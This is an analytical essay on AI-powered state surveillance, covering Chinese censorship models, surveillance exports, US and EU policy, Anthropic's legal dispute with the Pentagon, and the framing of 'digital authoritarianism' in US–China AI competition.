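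Fear of surveillance may fade, however. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that monitoring at first makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but that this effect weakens as they get used to it and learn how rarely anyone is punished. Acceptance of surveillance may also have limits. Their *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (2025) used two experiments with more than 2,000 people in China to examine how reactions depend on how intrusive a measure is and how aware people are that the state wants to control them.

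Deterrence also works badly if the false positives seem random. People obey partly because they expect the state to leave them alone if they do. If it is as likely to punish a loyal citizen as an organiser, obedience offers no protection. False positives are most useful to the government when they fall on people whose behaviour is close to what it wants to stop. Questioning people who donate to a mosque, as police in Xinjiang did, may frighten others into not donating. Flagging people for using too much electricity teaches others little except that anyone can be flagged.

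### Does censorship corrupt the data?

Fear makes it harder for a government to learn what people think, because frightened people hide their views. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that AI could make this problem worse. Democratic governments learn about their mistakes from elections, critics and the press. Authoritarian governments suppress much of that information, and officials falsify some of the rest to protect their careers. An AI system trained on such data may produce results that confirm what leaders already believe.

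They give an example from Xi's campaign against rural poverty, which he presented as a success for big data and AI. Some officials moved poor villagers into city apartments to improve the statistics, and the villagers then fell back into poverty. A model trained on those statistics would have learned that the policy worked.

The political scientist Eddie Yang tested a narrower version of the argument, about censorship software. This software learns from examples of forbidden posts, so it has fewer examples to learn from if people are too afraid to write them. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

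Yang obtained a model that a Chinese social media company used to score the political sensitivity of posts, and applied it to 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. The model was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression. According to Yang's summary in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), accuracy fell further in a crisis, when the government most needed the model and people suddenly wrote what they really thought.

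Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, explains that more data from censored platforms barely improved an AI model, but posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter improved it significantly because they included examples that censorship had removed in China. The posts only partly solved the problem, because people inside China use different slang and code words from Chinese speakers on Twitter.

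Yang's results are good evidence that censorship made one kind of software worse, but not that AI leaves the government worse informed than it would be without AI. The Party has ruled since 1949 with poor information about public opinion, and the officials who would otherwise look for dissent also depend on frightened citizens and falsified reports. Software that misses some dissent may still find more than those officials would.

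Censors can also react quickly to a subject that is missing from their data. In September 2025, a live microphone caught Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Posts about it spread on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed them. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) reports that one man's private joke about immortality on WeChat, China's main messaging app, never reached the colleague he sent it to. Once a human censor has noticed such a subject, blocking a few phrases may be enough to suppress it.

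### What do language models change?

Language models weaken the data argument because they learn from huge amounts of general text, including foreign text, and so depend less on examples of forbidden Chinese posts. Yang and Roberts had already pointed out in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies can improve AI used for repression.

They also make it cheap to read everything people write. Suppose each of the 10 million people in the example writes 1,000 words a day, or 10 billion words together. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so the police would need about 83,000 full-time readers. If a model costs a dollar per million words, it could read it all for $10,000 a day.

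Close reading could ease the calibration dilemma as well. The police could keep the loose setting and have a model read the messages of all 100,890 people it flags. If the model rightly cleared 95% of the harmless people and wrongly cleared 10% of the organisers, 810 organisers and about 5,000 harmless people would remain flagged. That is more organisers and fewer harmless people than under the strict setting, though the police would still have to choose a threshold. Molly Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Truex that greater accuracy might also reduce the backlash and so strengthen surveillance.

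This only works if people's messages give them away. A careful organiser who meets friends in a park and writes only about football will look harmless to any reader, so the police still learn less when people are afraid to write openly. Models will also misread some jokes and quotations.

Roberts and Pan raise further doubts. Chinese law requires public chatbots to avoid forbidden subjects, and a model that refuses to discuss politics may classify political messages poorly. The police can probably get around this by retraining an open-weight model. Pan also notes that language models produce so much new text that the total cost of sorting through it may not fall.

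Little evidence so far suggests that AI has made authoritarian control cheap. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, says it is unclear whether AI has significantly reduced China's public security costs, and that human censors still make the final decision in ambiguous cases. A Taiwanese institute estimated that China spent 1.33 trillion yuan (about $200 billion) on keeping order in 2019, more than its official military budget. Language models could not yet do much of the reading that surveillance requires in 2019, so current spending might be different.

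AI also saves labour more easily at a desk than on the street. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. But people still have to make the arrests, and Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that those who enforce a government's orders can shirk, disobey or defect, however much the government sees through its cameras. Amodei fears lasting AI-backed dictatorships partly because AI could one day carry out those orders itself.

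## Does China export surveillance, and what do democracies do themselves?

China sells AI surveillance technology to more countries than any other country does, and its sales lean towards autocracies and weak democracies. But other countries together account for most of the trade, and democracies use a good deal of the technology on their own residents. The main difference from China is that people in democracies can sometimes stop its use.

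### What Chinese companies sell

The simplest exports are cameras, which Hikvision and Dahua sell to shops and homeowners as well as police forces. Chinese companies also sell surveillance systems for whole cities, which Huawei markets as a "Safe City". These systems connect street cameras, number-plate readers and police radios to a command centre, where officers watch the screens and send out patrols. The supplier can add face recognition.

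China finances some of the surveillance systems its companies sell abroad. Ecuador used Chinese loans to build ECU-911, a national network begun in 2011 with equipment from Huawei and the state-owned company CEIEC. By 2019 it had about 4,300 cameras. The network handles emergency calls, but The New York Times reported that year that the footage also went to the domestic intelligence agency, which had a history of intimidating the government's opponents. China also trains foreign police. In 2024 its minister of public security said it would train 3,000 foreign officers over the following year.

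The best-known early count is *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, which the political scientist Steven Feldstein published in 2019 for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute. He found AI surveillance in 75 of 176 countries. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. About half of advanced democracies used the technology, a higher share than among autocracies. The index recorded only whether a country used AI surveillance, so a country with a few AI cameras in one city counted the same as China, despite its extensive surveillance in Xinjiang.

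### Who buys from China?

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, turned Feldstein's index into a much larger record of individual deals. They began with the 1,300 sources in his bibliography, of which 313 described a real sale. They then searched company websites and news reports. Software picked out possible deals, and people checked them. The resulting record covers 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, in which 36 countries sold to 136. Chinese companies made 250 of the deals, or 15%, and American companies made 215.

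The economists then divided the 100 largest economies by how democratic they were. The table gives the average number of deals per importing country.

| Importing countries | Deals with all suppliers | Deals with Chinese suppliers | Deals with American suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mature democracies | 18.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Weak democracies and autocracies | 8.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies, which tend to be richer, made more than twice as many deals as weak democracies and autocracies. But Chinese companies had only 9% of the business in mature democracies, compared with 26% in the others.

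Autocracies might buy more of everything from China, so the economists compared surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as laser machinery. China sold those products about as widely to mature democracies as to autocracies and weak democracies. Relative to those products, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American sales showed no such pattern. American companies may keep quiet about sales to unpleasant governments, but China still stood out when the economists compared it only with exporters other than the United States.

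The timing of purchases is a better clue to what the buyers want. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a Chinese surveillance deal in the same year rose by seven to ten percentage points. The chance had not risen before the unrest. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, and neither did purchases from the US. The evidence is moderate because the simplest version of the test narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

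A record of deals also cannot show what happened after the equipment arrived. Some buyers were private companies, and the economists knew the price of only about 5% of the contracts.

### Is Beijing exporting its political model?

The trade data are more consistent with buyers seeking help than with a Chinese campaign to spread autocracy. Beraja and colleagues found that countries receiving more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy China's surveillance AI. When a country had unrest, its purchases of Chinese weapons rose, but Chinese investment in its infrastructure did not. Beijing may still be quietly subsidising the sales, which the economists could not test. Its loans and police training do make buying easier.

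In Uganda, the demand for surveillance came from the buyer. President Yoweri Museveni, in power since 1986, called for street cameras after a series of murders, including that of a senior police officer in 2017. The police then bought a $126 million network from Huawei. In November 2020, the arrest of the opposition candidate Bobi Wine set off protests in which at least 54 people died. Police said they were using the cameras and face recognition to find suspects, and they arrested hundreds of people.

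The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had also helped Ugandan intelligence officers break into Wine's messages, which Huawei denied. The newspaper found no evidence that Beijing had ordered this or that Huawei executives in China knew about it. Museveni's government was jailing opponents long before it had Huawei's cameras, so it had little need for a Chinese model of repression.

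Exports can do harm even without such a plan. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought the most Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. These numbers are small, and chance alone would produce a gap this unusual nearly one time in five. Elections also became less free and fair in countries that bought during unrest. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that the purchases caused this decline, and think a government's wish for more control may explain both. They found a similar but less certain decline where such governments had bought from the US, so the buyer may matter more than the seller.

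### American suppliers to the Chinese police

American companies "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state, according to the Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation* (2025). Over about 25 years, they sold billions of dollars of technology to Chinese police, government bodies and surveillance companies, despite repeated warnings from Congress and the press. In 2009, for instance, IBM worked with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, on the Golden Shield, the police programme whose effects Xu measured.

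Leaked emails described in the Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP's investigation* show that IBM's agents in China sold its i2 software, which maps connections between people, to the Xinjiang police during the 2010s. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, bought it too.

IBM called any such dealings "old, stale interactions", and said it did not know of any abuse today and could not control it. That is a weak defence of sales in the 2010s, when the Chinese police's treatment of dissidents was already well known. Most of the companies that replied to the Associated Press said they had complied with the law, and they may well have. Congress had restricted exports of crime-control equipment to China after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, but those rules did little to stop sales of general-purpose computers and software.

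The phrase "designed and built" describes the foundations better than the current system. Chinese companies make the cameras and hold most of the contracts in recent purchase records, so if American suppliers left today, the Chinese police would lose much less than they would have 20 years ago.

Beraja and colleagues found that only three of the 23 American companies in their data had published a voluntary ban on some sales of surveillance AI. IBM's ban depends on the type of government, Microsoft's covers police departments, and Google's covers all governments. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican critic of the industry, complained that companies would not cooperate with Congress, which he said would eventually have to subpoena them, according to the Associated Press' *Lawmakers and activists call for action*.

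### Immigration enforcement and policing in the US

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has tools that resemble several steps of the Chinese system. In 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that ICE officers were using a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and compare their faces with about 200 million government images. People cannot refuse the scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens. Bennie Thompson, a Democratic congressman, said ICE officials had told his committee that officers could trust a match over a birth certificate. If so, officers could detain a US citizen because of a false match.

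ICE also combines records. In April 2025 it awarded the data company Palantir about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a platform that helps officials choose whom to deport and track who has left. It broadly resembles the Xinjiang platform, but ICE is looking for people it believes it can legally deport, while the police in Xinjiang investigated people for harmless everyday acts.

That distinction weakens when the government screens people for their opinions. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that the administration's wider policy of arresting and deporting foreign academics for pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment.

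Local police mostly use face recognition after a crime, to compare a face from a video with stored photographs. No federal law specifically governs this. Some cities ban it, while others leave the rules largely to the police. Many forces have used Clearview AI, a company that has copied tens of billions of photographs from the internet.

### What does the EU forbid?

The European Union has much stricter rules on paper. Since February 2, 2025, its AI Act has banned building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately copying photographs from the internet, as Clearview did. It also bans software that infers people's race or political views from their faces, or that predicts crime based only on someone's profile or personality.

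The Act also bans police from using live face recognition to identify people in public, with three exceptions:

- finding missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping
- preventing a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life
- finding suspects in certain serious crimes, such as murder

A country has to pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions. A judge or independent authority must also approve each use, but in an emergency the police can start first and request approval within 24 hours.

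Under the EU's AI Act, police can still run face recognition on recorded footage. The Act classes this as "high-risk", so it requires safeguards such as testing and human oversight. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The Act does not cover systems that governments use only for national security. This is a large gap because governments usually cite national security to justify political surveillance.

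In March 2025, soon after the ban took effect, Hungary's parliament allowed police to use face recognition to identify people at prohibited events, including the Budapest Pride march. Civil liberties lawyers argued that this broke the AI Act, but that depended partly on whether the police matched faces during the march or some time afterwards. At least 100,000 people marched that June anyway, and the police decided not to penalise them.

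### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disputed whether the military could use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted contracts that permitted "any lawful use" of AI models. Anthropic refused to allow the use of its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was illegal.

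The disagreement was about what the law already permits. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) points out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, yet agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers. *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (Patel, 2026) also warns that the Pentagon could use commercial language models to surveil Americans.

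President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded on February 27 and March 3 by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that might enable spying or sabotage. They also told every federal agency to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night of February 27 and later added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans.

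Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government's actions were unlawful and described its evidence as "slim". *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she considered the designation "unlawful retaliation".

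On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority held that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute gave the department enough reason to think the model might be unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

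Lin's ruling remained in effect after the appeals court's decision, so Anthropic had won under one law and lost under the other. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it had lost, and that case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has, since 2018, reversed several rulings that favoured the government (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

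Supporters of the Pentagon argue that elected governments should decide how to use military technology. Joel Thayer says in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company can turn down the work, but it can't embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a reasonable argument about who should be in charge, but it is less reassuring about surveillance, because "lawful" includes buying data that the police would need a warrant to demand. It also doesn't explain why the government had to blacklist Anthropic when it could have chosen another supplier.

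A company's refusal does little to protect the public, as OpenAI's agreement showed. The two lawsuits are about how the government may punish a supplier, so they leave open how far it may use AI to watch Americans.

### How different are democracies from China?

Many of the differences between American and Chinese surveillance are of degree. Agencies in both countries match faces and join databases, and both have used AI to look for people with particular political views. China does this to far more people and imposes much harsher penalties. Formal safeguards are not always stronger in the United States. Hong Kong's police require a supervisor's approval and a log for each use of face recognition, which is more than some American police forces have required.

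Democracies differ in kind from China because their people can challenge their government. Anthropic sued the Defense Department, won in one of two courts and carried on selling its models. Hikvision would be very unlikely to sue China's Ministry of Public Security for the right to refuse a contract in Xinjiang. People sent to the camps because of the Xinjiang platform had no lawyer, no local newspaper that could investigate their cases, and no way to vote out the officials responsible.

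These protections often arrive late. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches, after software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a blurry shop video. He sued, and in a 2024 settlement, more than four years after the arrest, the police agreed not to arrest anyone on the basis of a face-recognition match alone and to review cases back to 2017.

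A legal limit on police use of face recognition failed in New Orleans. A 2022 city ordinance let police use the technology only to look for particular suspects in violent crimes, but from early 2023 a private network of more than 200 cameras scanned passers-by for people on a watchlist and sent alerts to officers' phones. The police chief paused the alerts in April 2025, a month before The Washington Post made them public.

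## How do Western policymakers describe the problem, and is the description fair?

Western policymakers often describe Chinese surveillance as "digital authoritarianism", meaning governments' use of digital technology to repress or control people. The term fairly describes what happened in Xinjiang, but it becomes less fair when policymakers use Xinjiang to argue for subsidies and alliances that would do little for people there.

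### Three claims in one term

People who use the term may be making any of three claims, which call for different policies.

| Claim | What is wrong | Policies it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human rights | Police use technology to persecute people | Stop supplying abusive agencies in any country, and help their victims |
| Contest between political systems | China offers a model of government that other countries may copy | Set a better example at home, and offer alternatives to Chinese technology |
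| National security | A rival state gains power by leading in AI | Spend more on AI and chips, and limit what the rival can buy |

Protecting victims of surveillance can conflict with preserving American power. Suppose an American company wants to sell face recognition to the secret police of a friendly monarchy. Someone who cares mainly about victims would block the sale, but someone who cares mainly about American power might approve it so that a Chinese company doesn't get the contract.

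### How the term spread

Similar terms are older, such as "networked authoritarianism," which the journalist Rebecca MacKinnon used to describe China in 2011. "Digital authoritarianism" became common in 2018, after Nicholas Wright, a British neurologist who studies AI and politics, used it in Foreign Affairs that July. He argued that AI would give authoritarian countries "a plausible alternative to liberal democracy" for the first time since the Cold War. Democracy Digest's *AI prompts new competition* reports that he compared the coming struggle to the 20th century's contest between democracy, fascism and communism. Much of this claim about political systems was a forecast. Axios' *Orwellian surveillance is changing us, and it's powered by AI* (2018) reported that Wright foresaw round-the-clock AI surveillance in China.

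Later that year Freedom House, a Washington non-profit then funded mostly by the US government, put the term in the title of its annual report on internet freedom. *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism* (Shahbaz, 2018) argued that a group of countries was copying China's censorship and automated surveillance. Chinese officials had held seminars or training on media and information management with representatives of 36 of the 65 countries studied, and Chinese companies had supplied AI surveillance to 18 of the 65.

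The evidence that this training changed policy was weak. Vietnamese officials attended a course in April 2017, and in 2018 Vietnam introduced a cybersecurity law much like China's. But Vietnam is a one-party communist state with its own reasons to want such a law, and Shahbaz admitted that it was not always clear what happened at the seminars.

Shahbaz blamed China most, but also criticised Russia, Egypt and Iran. He lowered the United States' score too, partly because Congress had renewed a law that lets intelligence agencies collect some Americans' messages without a warrant. He suggested export controls and sanctions on companies that enable abuses, but thought the best remedy was for democracies to prove they had a better way to manage the internet.

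### The National Security Commission on AI

In March 2021 a commission that Congress set up to advise on AI and national security published its final report. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice-chair. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China's use of AI at home "a chilling precedent" for anyone who values liberty. They also wrote that the US "must win the AI competition" with China, and asked for perhaps $35 billion for chip factories and $40 billion for AI research.

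They did not explain how an American chip factory would help a person in a Xinjiang camp. They did give a good separate reason to build one, which was that a single plant 110 miles across the water from China made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. That argument is about national security and does not depend on China's use of surveillance.

The NSCAI made a similar leap in its foreign policy chapter, *A Favorable International Technology Order*. It listed five parts of the "authoritarian challenge", starting with competition for Western technology companies' share of the world market, then China's leverage over countries that use its technology. Repressive governments' easy access to digital tools came after both. A Chinese company selling more phones than an American one is not an example of authoritarianism, though it may be a problem for the American company.

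The commission's proposed remedy was a coalition of allies that would set standards, coordinate export controls and pay for alternatives to Chinese infrastructure. That August, Schmidt (2021) urged democracies to stand up for "their own values and strategic interests". Values and interests often coincide, but governments sometimes have to choose between them.

### The 2019 blacklist

The clearest case of a policy based on the human rights claim predates the commission's report. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations on its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may sell to them. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang, including a police college. The other eight were companies, among them Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime, Megvii and the speech-recognition company iFlytek.

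The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cited "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. Suppliers now needed a licence to sell the 28 listed organisations anything covered by American export rules, and for most products officials would refuse the licence by default. The law firm Baker McKenzie thought this was the first time the Commerce Department had used the list against companies over human rights abuses that did not otherwise involve goods under its control.

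The legal ground was that the 28 had acted against US foreign policy interests, so officials had to present harm to Uyghurs as harm to American interests. This was partly a legal formality, but it also made the measure easier to dismiss as a move in the trade war. The department announced the measure on October 7, days before trade talks with China, and said the two were unrelated.

The blacklist had some early effects outside China. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology began reviewing a joint project with SenseTime, according to WorldECR (2019), a trade journal on export controls. But Hikvision's annual revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 81 billion in 2021. The blacklist did not bar anyone from buying its cameras, and Chinese companies could make or stockpile many of the parts.

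There is no good evidence that the blacklist reduced surveillance in Xinjiang. Most of the Xinjiang purchase records that C4ADS searched date from 2020 or later, so the authorities kept buying. They might have bought more or better equipment without the restrictions, but no study has measured this. A supplier can have good reason to refuse to take part in abuse even if the police find another supplier.

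### Export controls for human rights

The Biden administration tried to turn this approach into a general policy. In September 2021, American and European officials agreed in Pittsburgh on the need to control technologies that "may be misused" in ways that lead to serious human rights violations (Corporate Accountability Lab, *Export Controls and Human Rights*, 2021). Their wording covered misuse by any government.

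In December 2021, at President Biden's Summit for Democracy, the US, Australia, Denmark and Norway started the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative. In *Joint Statement on the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative*, Biden, Morrison and colleagues (2021) wrote that "authoritarian governments" were increasingly using surveillance tools.

The measures were broader than that wording. In describing the initiative, the White House (2021) cited its blacklisting of Chinese organisations over Xinjiang, but also of NSO Group and Candiru, two companies from Israel, an American ally. Both had supplied spyware that governments used against journalists and activists. Weeks after the listing, the rating agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on its debts. A blacklist probably hurts a small company with large debts more than it hurts Hikvision, which has a huge domestic market.

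In March 2023 the US and 23 other governments endorsed a code of conduct. They promised to consider human rights when reviewing exports and to share information about risky sales (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Biden Administration and International Partners Release Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative*, 2023). Israel did not endorse the code. It is non-binding, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) could not yet tell whether it would change American licensing. The Commerce Department keeps individual licence decisions confidential, so outsiders still have little way to find out.

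The US also changed its own export rules to name the protection of human rights, as Gibson Dunn's *U.S. and International Partners Adopt New Code of Conduct for Export Controls* (2023) explains. The change is binding, and officials no longer need to imply that abuse matters only because it harms some other American interest.

### From Xinjiang to supply chains

Under the second Trump administration, human rights have played a much smaller part in AI policy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, begins by saying that the US is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It does not mention Xinjiang. Surveillance comes up where the administration complains about international bodies and accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition, according to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan's remedy is for American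 diplomats to promote innovation and American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

The administration also proposed exporting American chips, models and software to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The deals would have to meet American security requirements, but the plan set no conditions on how buyers treat their own people. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* concluded that the plan put American technological primacy first and treated partners mostly as customers or obstacles.

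Some analysts outside government also treat China's influence over AI rules mainly as a threat to American power. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes Chinese diplomats' work at the United Nations this way.

The main American coalition on AI is now Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on chips and the materials needed to make them. Britain was among the first to sign its declaration, in December 2025. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies, joined soon afterwards (Hudson Institute, 2026). The EU signed in June 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes this as a step for AI and supply-chain security among "trusted allies and partners".

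In August 2026 the State Department drafted a letter telling 35 countries to "choose deliberately" between the American coalition and China's rival framework, according to *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026). Kazakhstan had joined both, as *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026) reports.

Pax Silica is not a coalition against digital authoritarianism, because it includes countries that sided with China in a UN vote on human rights. In August 2022 the UN human rights office found that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims might amount to crimes against humanity. That October, the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the finding. Three countries in the coalition, Qatar, the UAE and Kazakhstan, voted with China. They may still be useful partners for securing chips.

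Freedom House has moved in the opposite direction from Washington. Its report *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) blames "governments across the ideological spectrum" for new barriers online. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Freedom House still rates the US as free but has lowered the country's score over the years, partly because federal authorities have put online activists under mass surveillance.

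### What Chinese officials answer

Chinese officials reject the human rights claim. After the 2019 blacklisting, the foreign ministry spokesman Geng Shuang denied that the abuses existed and told Washington to stop interfering in China's internal affairs. The UN finding is a strong reason not to believe him, because it did not come from the US or any other rival of China.

Beijing has a more substantial answer to the claim about political systems. Its policy paper *China: Democracy That Works*, published days before the Summit for Democracy, to which Biden had not invited China, argues that no country has the right to define democracy for the rest. Chinese officials also point often to American surveillance, especially the mass data collection that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it does not excuse what China has done in Xinjiang.

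China's foreign ministry answered the 2026 letter by saying that countries should not have to form blocs over AI. Its spokesman Lin Jian said each country could choose partners according to its "national conditions and development needs". Many governments that want cheap technology from both sides probably agree. But Uyghurs in Xinjiang had no say in China's choice of surveillance suppliers.

### What Uyghurs and Kazakhs have asked for

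The World Uyghur Congress and the Uyghur Human Rights Project, two groups run mainly by exiles, have pressed Western governments for sanctions and an end to purchases from Hikvision and Dahua, measures that American China hawks also support. Some Uyghurs also make the wider argument about political systems. Nury Turkel, a Uyghur-American lawyer who has chaired the US Commission on International Religious Freedom, has warned that methods China developed to control Uyghurs threaten freedom elsewhere.

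But much of what the victims want, such as finding out where their relatives are and having somewhere safe to live, has nothing to do with which country leads in AI. In Kazakhstan, a group called Atajurt collected video testimony from people whose relatives had disappeared into the camps. Kazakh authorities arrested its leader, Serikzhan Bilash, in March 2019 and released him that August after he agreed to give up his activism.

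Western governments could do more to help Uyghurs without winning an AI race against China. The US admitted no Uyghurs through its refugee programme in the 2021 fiscal year, even though it had officially accused China of genocide that January. Some Uyghurs reached the US in other ways and applied for asylum.

### Is the description fair?

A common criticism is that the term labels a camera authoritarian because a Chinese company made it, regardless of how it is used. As the trade data showed, companies from other countries make most of the world's AI surveillance deals. The best reply is that few governments have used the technology as harshly as China did in Xinjiang, and that the policy can target conduct, since the US has blacklisted Israeli companies too. The criticism applies much better to the 2025 plan's complaint about facial-recognition standards, which was about who was shaping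 them.

The term can also make the technology sound more powerful than it is. Shahbaz wrote in 2018 that China's social credit system rated citizens' "trustworthiness" and was due for a full launch in 2020, but no national score ever appeared.

The Xinjiang platform showed that the police do not need advanced AI to ruin someone's life, as defenders of the term can point out. But this defence weakens the national security claim, because an American lead in frontier models would not deprive the police of such simple tools.

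Whether the term excuses surveillance by democracies depends on who is using it. In *Upholding Democratic Values*, a chapter on American agencies, the national security commission (NSCAI) warned that police use of facial recognition might be outpacing the rules and recommended ways for people to challenge government decisions made with AI. Schmidt also told Congress that the US had to offer a "democratic" model of using AI in response to digital authoritarianism, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), which gives critics a standard to hold the government to.

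The 2025 plan did the reverse by threatening to withhold some federal money from states with burdensome AI rules. Defense One's *How the White House AI plan helps, and hurts* (2025) reported concern that these rules could include limits on facial recognition. If they do, Washington would be weakening protections against surveillance at home to beat a country it criticises for surveillance.

The most serious charge against policymakers is that they use the victims of surveillance to win support for industrial policy. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* criticised the commission's 2021 report for encouraging a military technology race with China. The commission included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, companies that stood to gain from more government spending on AI. But mixed motives do not make the claims about Xinjiang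 false, and a policy that helps American companies might also help Uyghurs.

A better test of sincerity is what governments do when helping the victims conflicts with their other interests. President Trump said in 2020 that he had held off on sanctions against Chinese officials over the camps because "we were in the middle of a major trade deal". He imposed them that July, after signing the first part of the deal.

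Congress did better in 2021, when it passed the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act. The law bans imports from Xinjiang unless the importer can show that no forced labour went into making them. Business lobbyists had tried to weaken it because it would disrupt companies' supply chains, but an earlier version passed the House by 428 votes to one.

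## What are the US and China competing over, and by what means?

The US and China compete over at least five things: the best model, computing power, the use of AI across the economy, military use, and whose technology other countries use. The US leads in the first two, and the others are harder to judge. The main US tool is its control over AI chips. China's main tools are its own chip industry, its control over rare earths and the free release of models.

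### Five contests

The best Chinese models are perhaps three to six months behind the American ones, and China is further behind in computing power. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, puts the computing power installed in the US at about six times the total available to Chinese firms.

Measures of AI adoption in the two countries conflict. Microsoft estimated that about 28% of working-age Americans used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 16% of people in China. But China's official internet survey counted 515 million users of generative AI by June 2025, more than a third of the population. Microsoft's estimate starts from data on the use of its own products, which probably makes Chinese use harder to measure. Neither figure measures how much useful work AI does. China has far more automated factories where AI could be used. It installed 295,000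 industrial robots in 2024, more than eight times as many as the US, though many such robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI.

Public evidence is weakest for military use. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, and China publishes no comparable figure. Budgets are also weak evidence of which side's drones would work better in a war.

The US and China are also competing over whose technology other countries run. Chinese models made up 17% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, narrowly ahead of American ones at 16%. These figures leave out the closed American models that many companies pay to use, because those can't be downloaded. In *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, Hsiao (2026) reports that even American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

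### Is it a race?

Calling the contest over the best model a "race" makes sense if whoever builds it first keeps a lasting advantage. The main reason to expect this is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. If models could design their successors without human help, a lead of a few months might grow until no rival could catch up. Rhodium Group thinks recursive self-improvement may be near but has not happened yet, and describes disagreement over what would follow. Anthropic and many supporters of tight chip controls think the US has a limited time to use its lead in computing power. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, sees self-improvement as a normal step in AI's development. If he is right, being ahead in a particular month matters much less.

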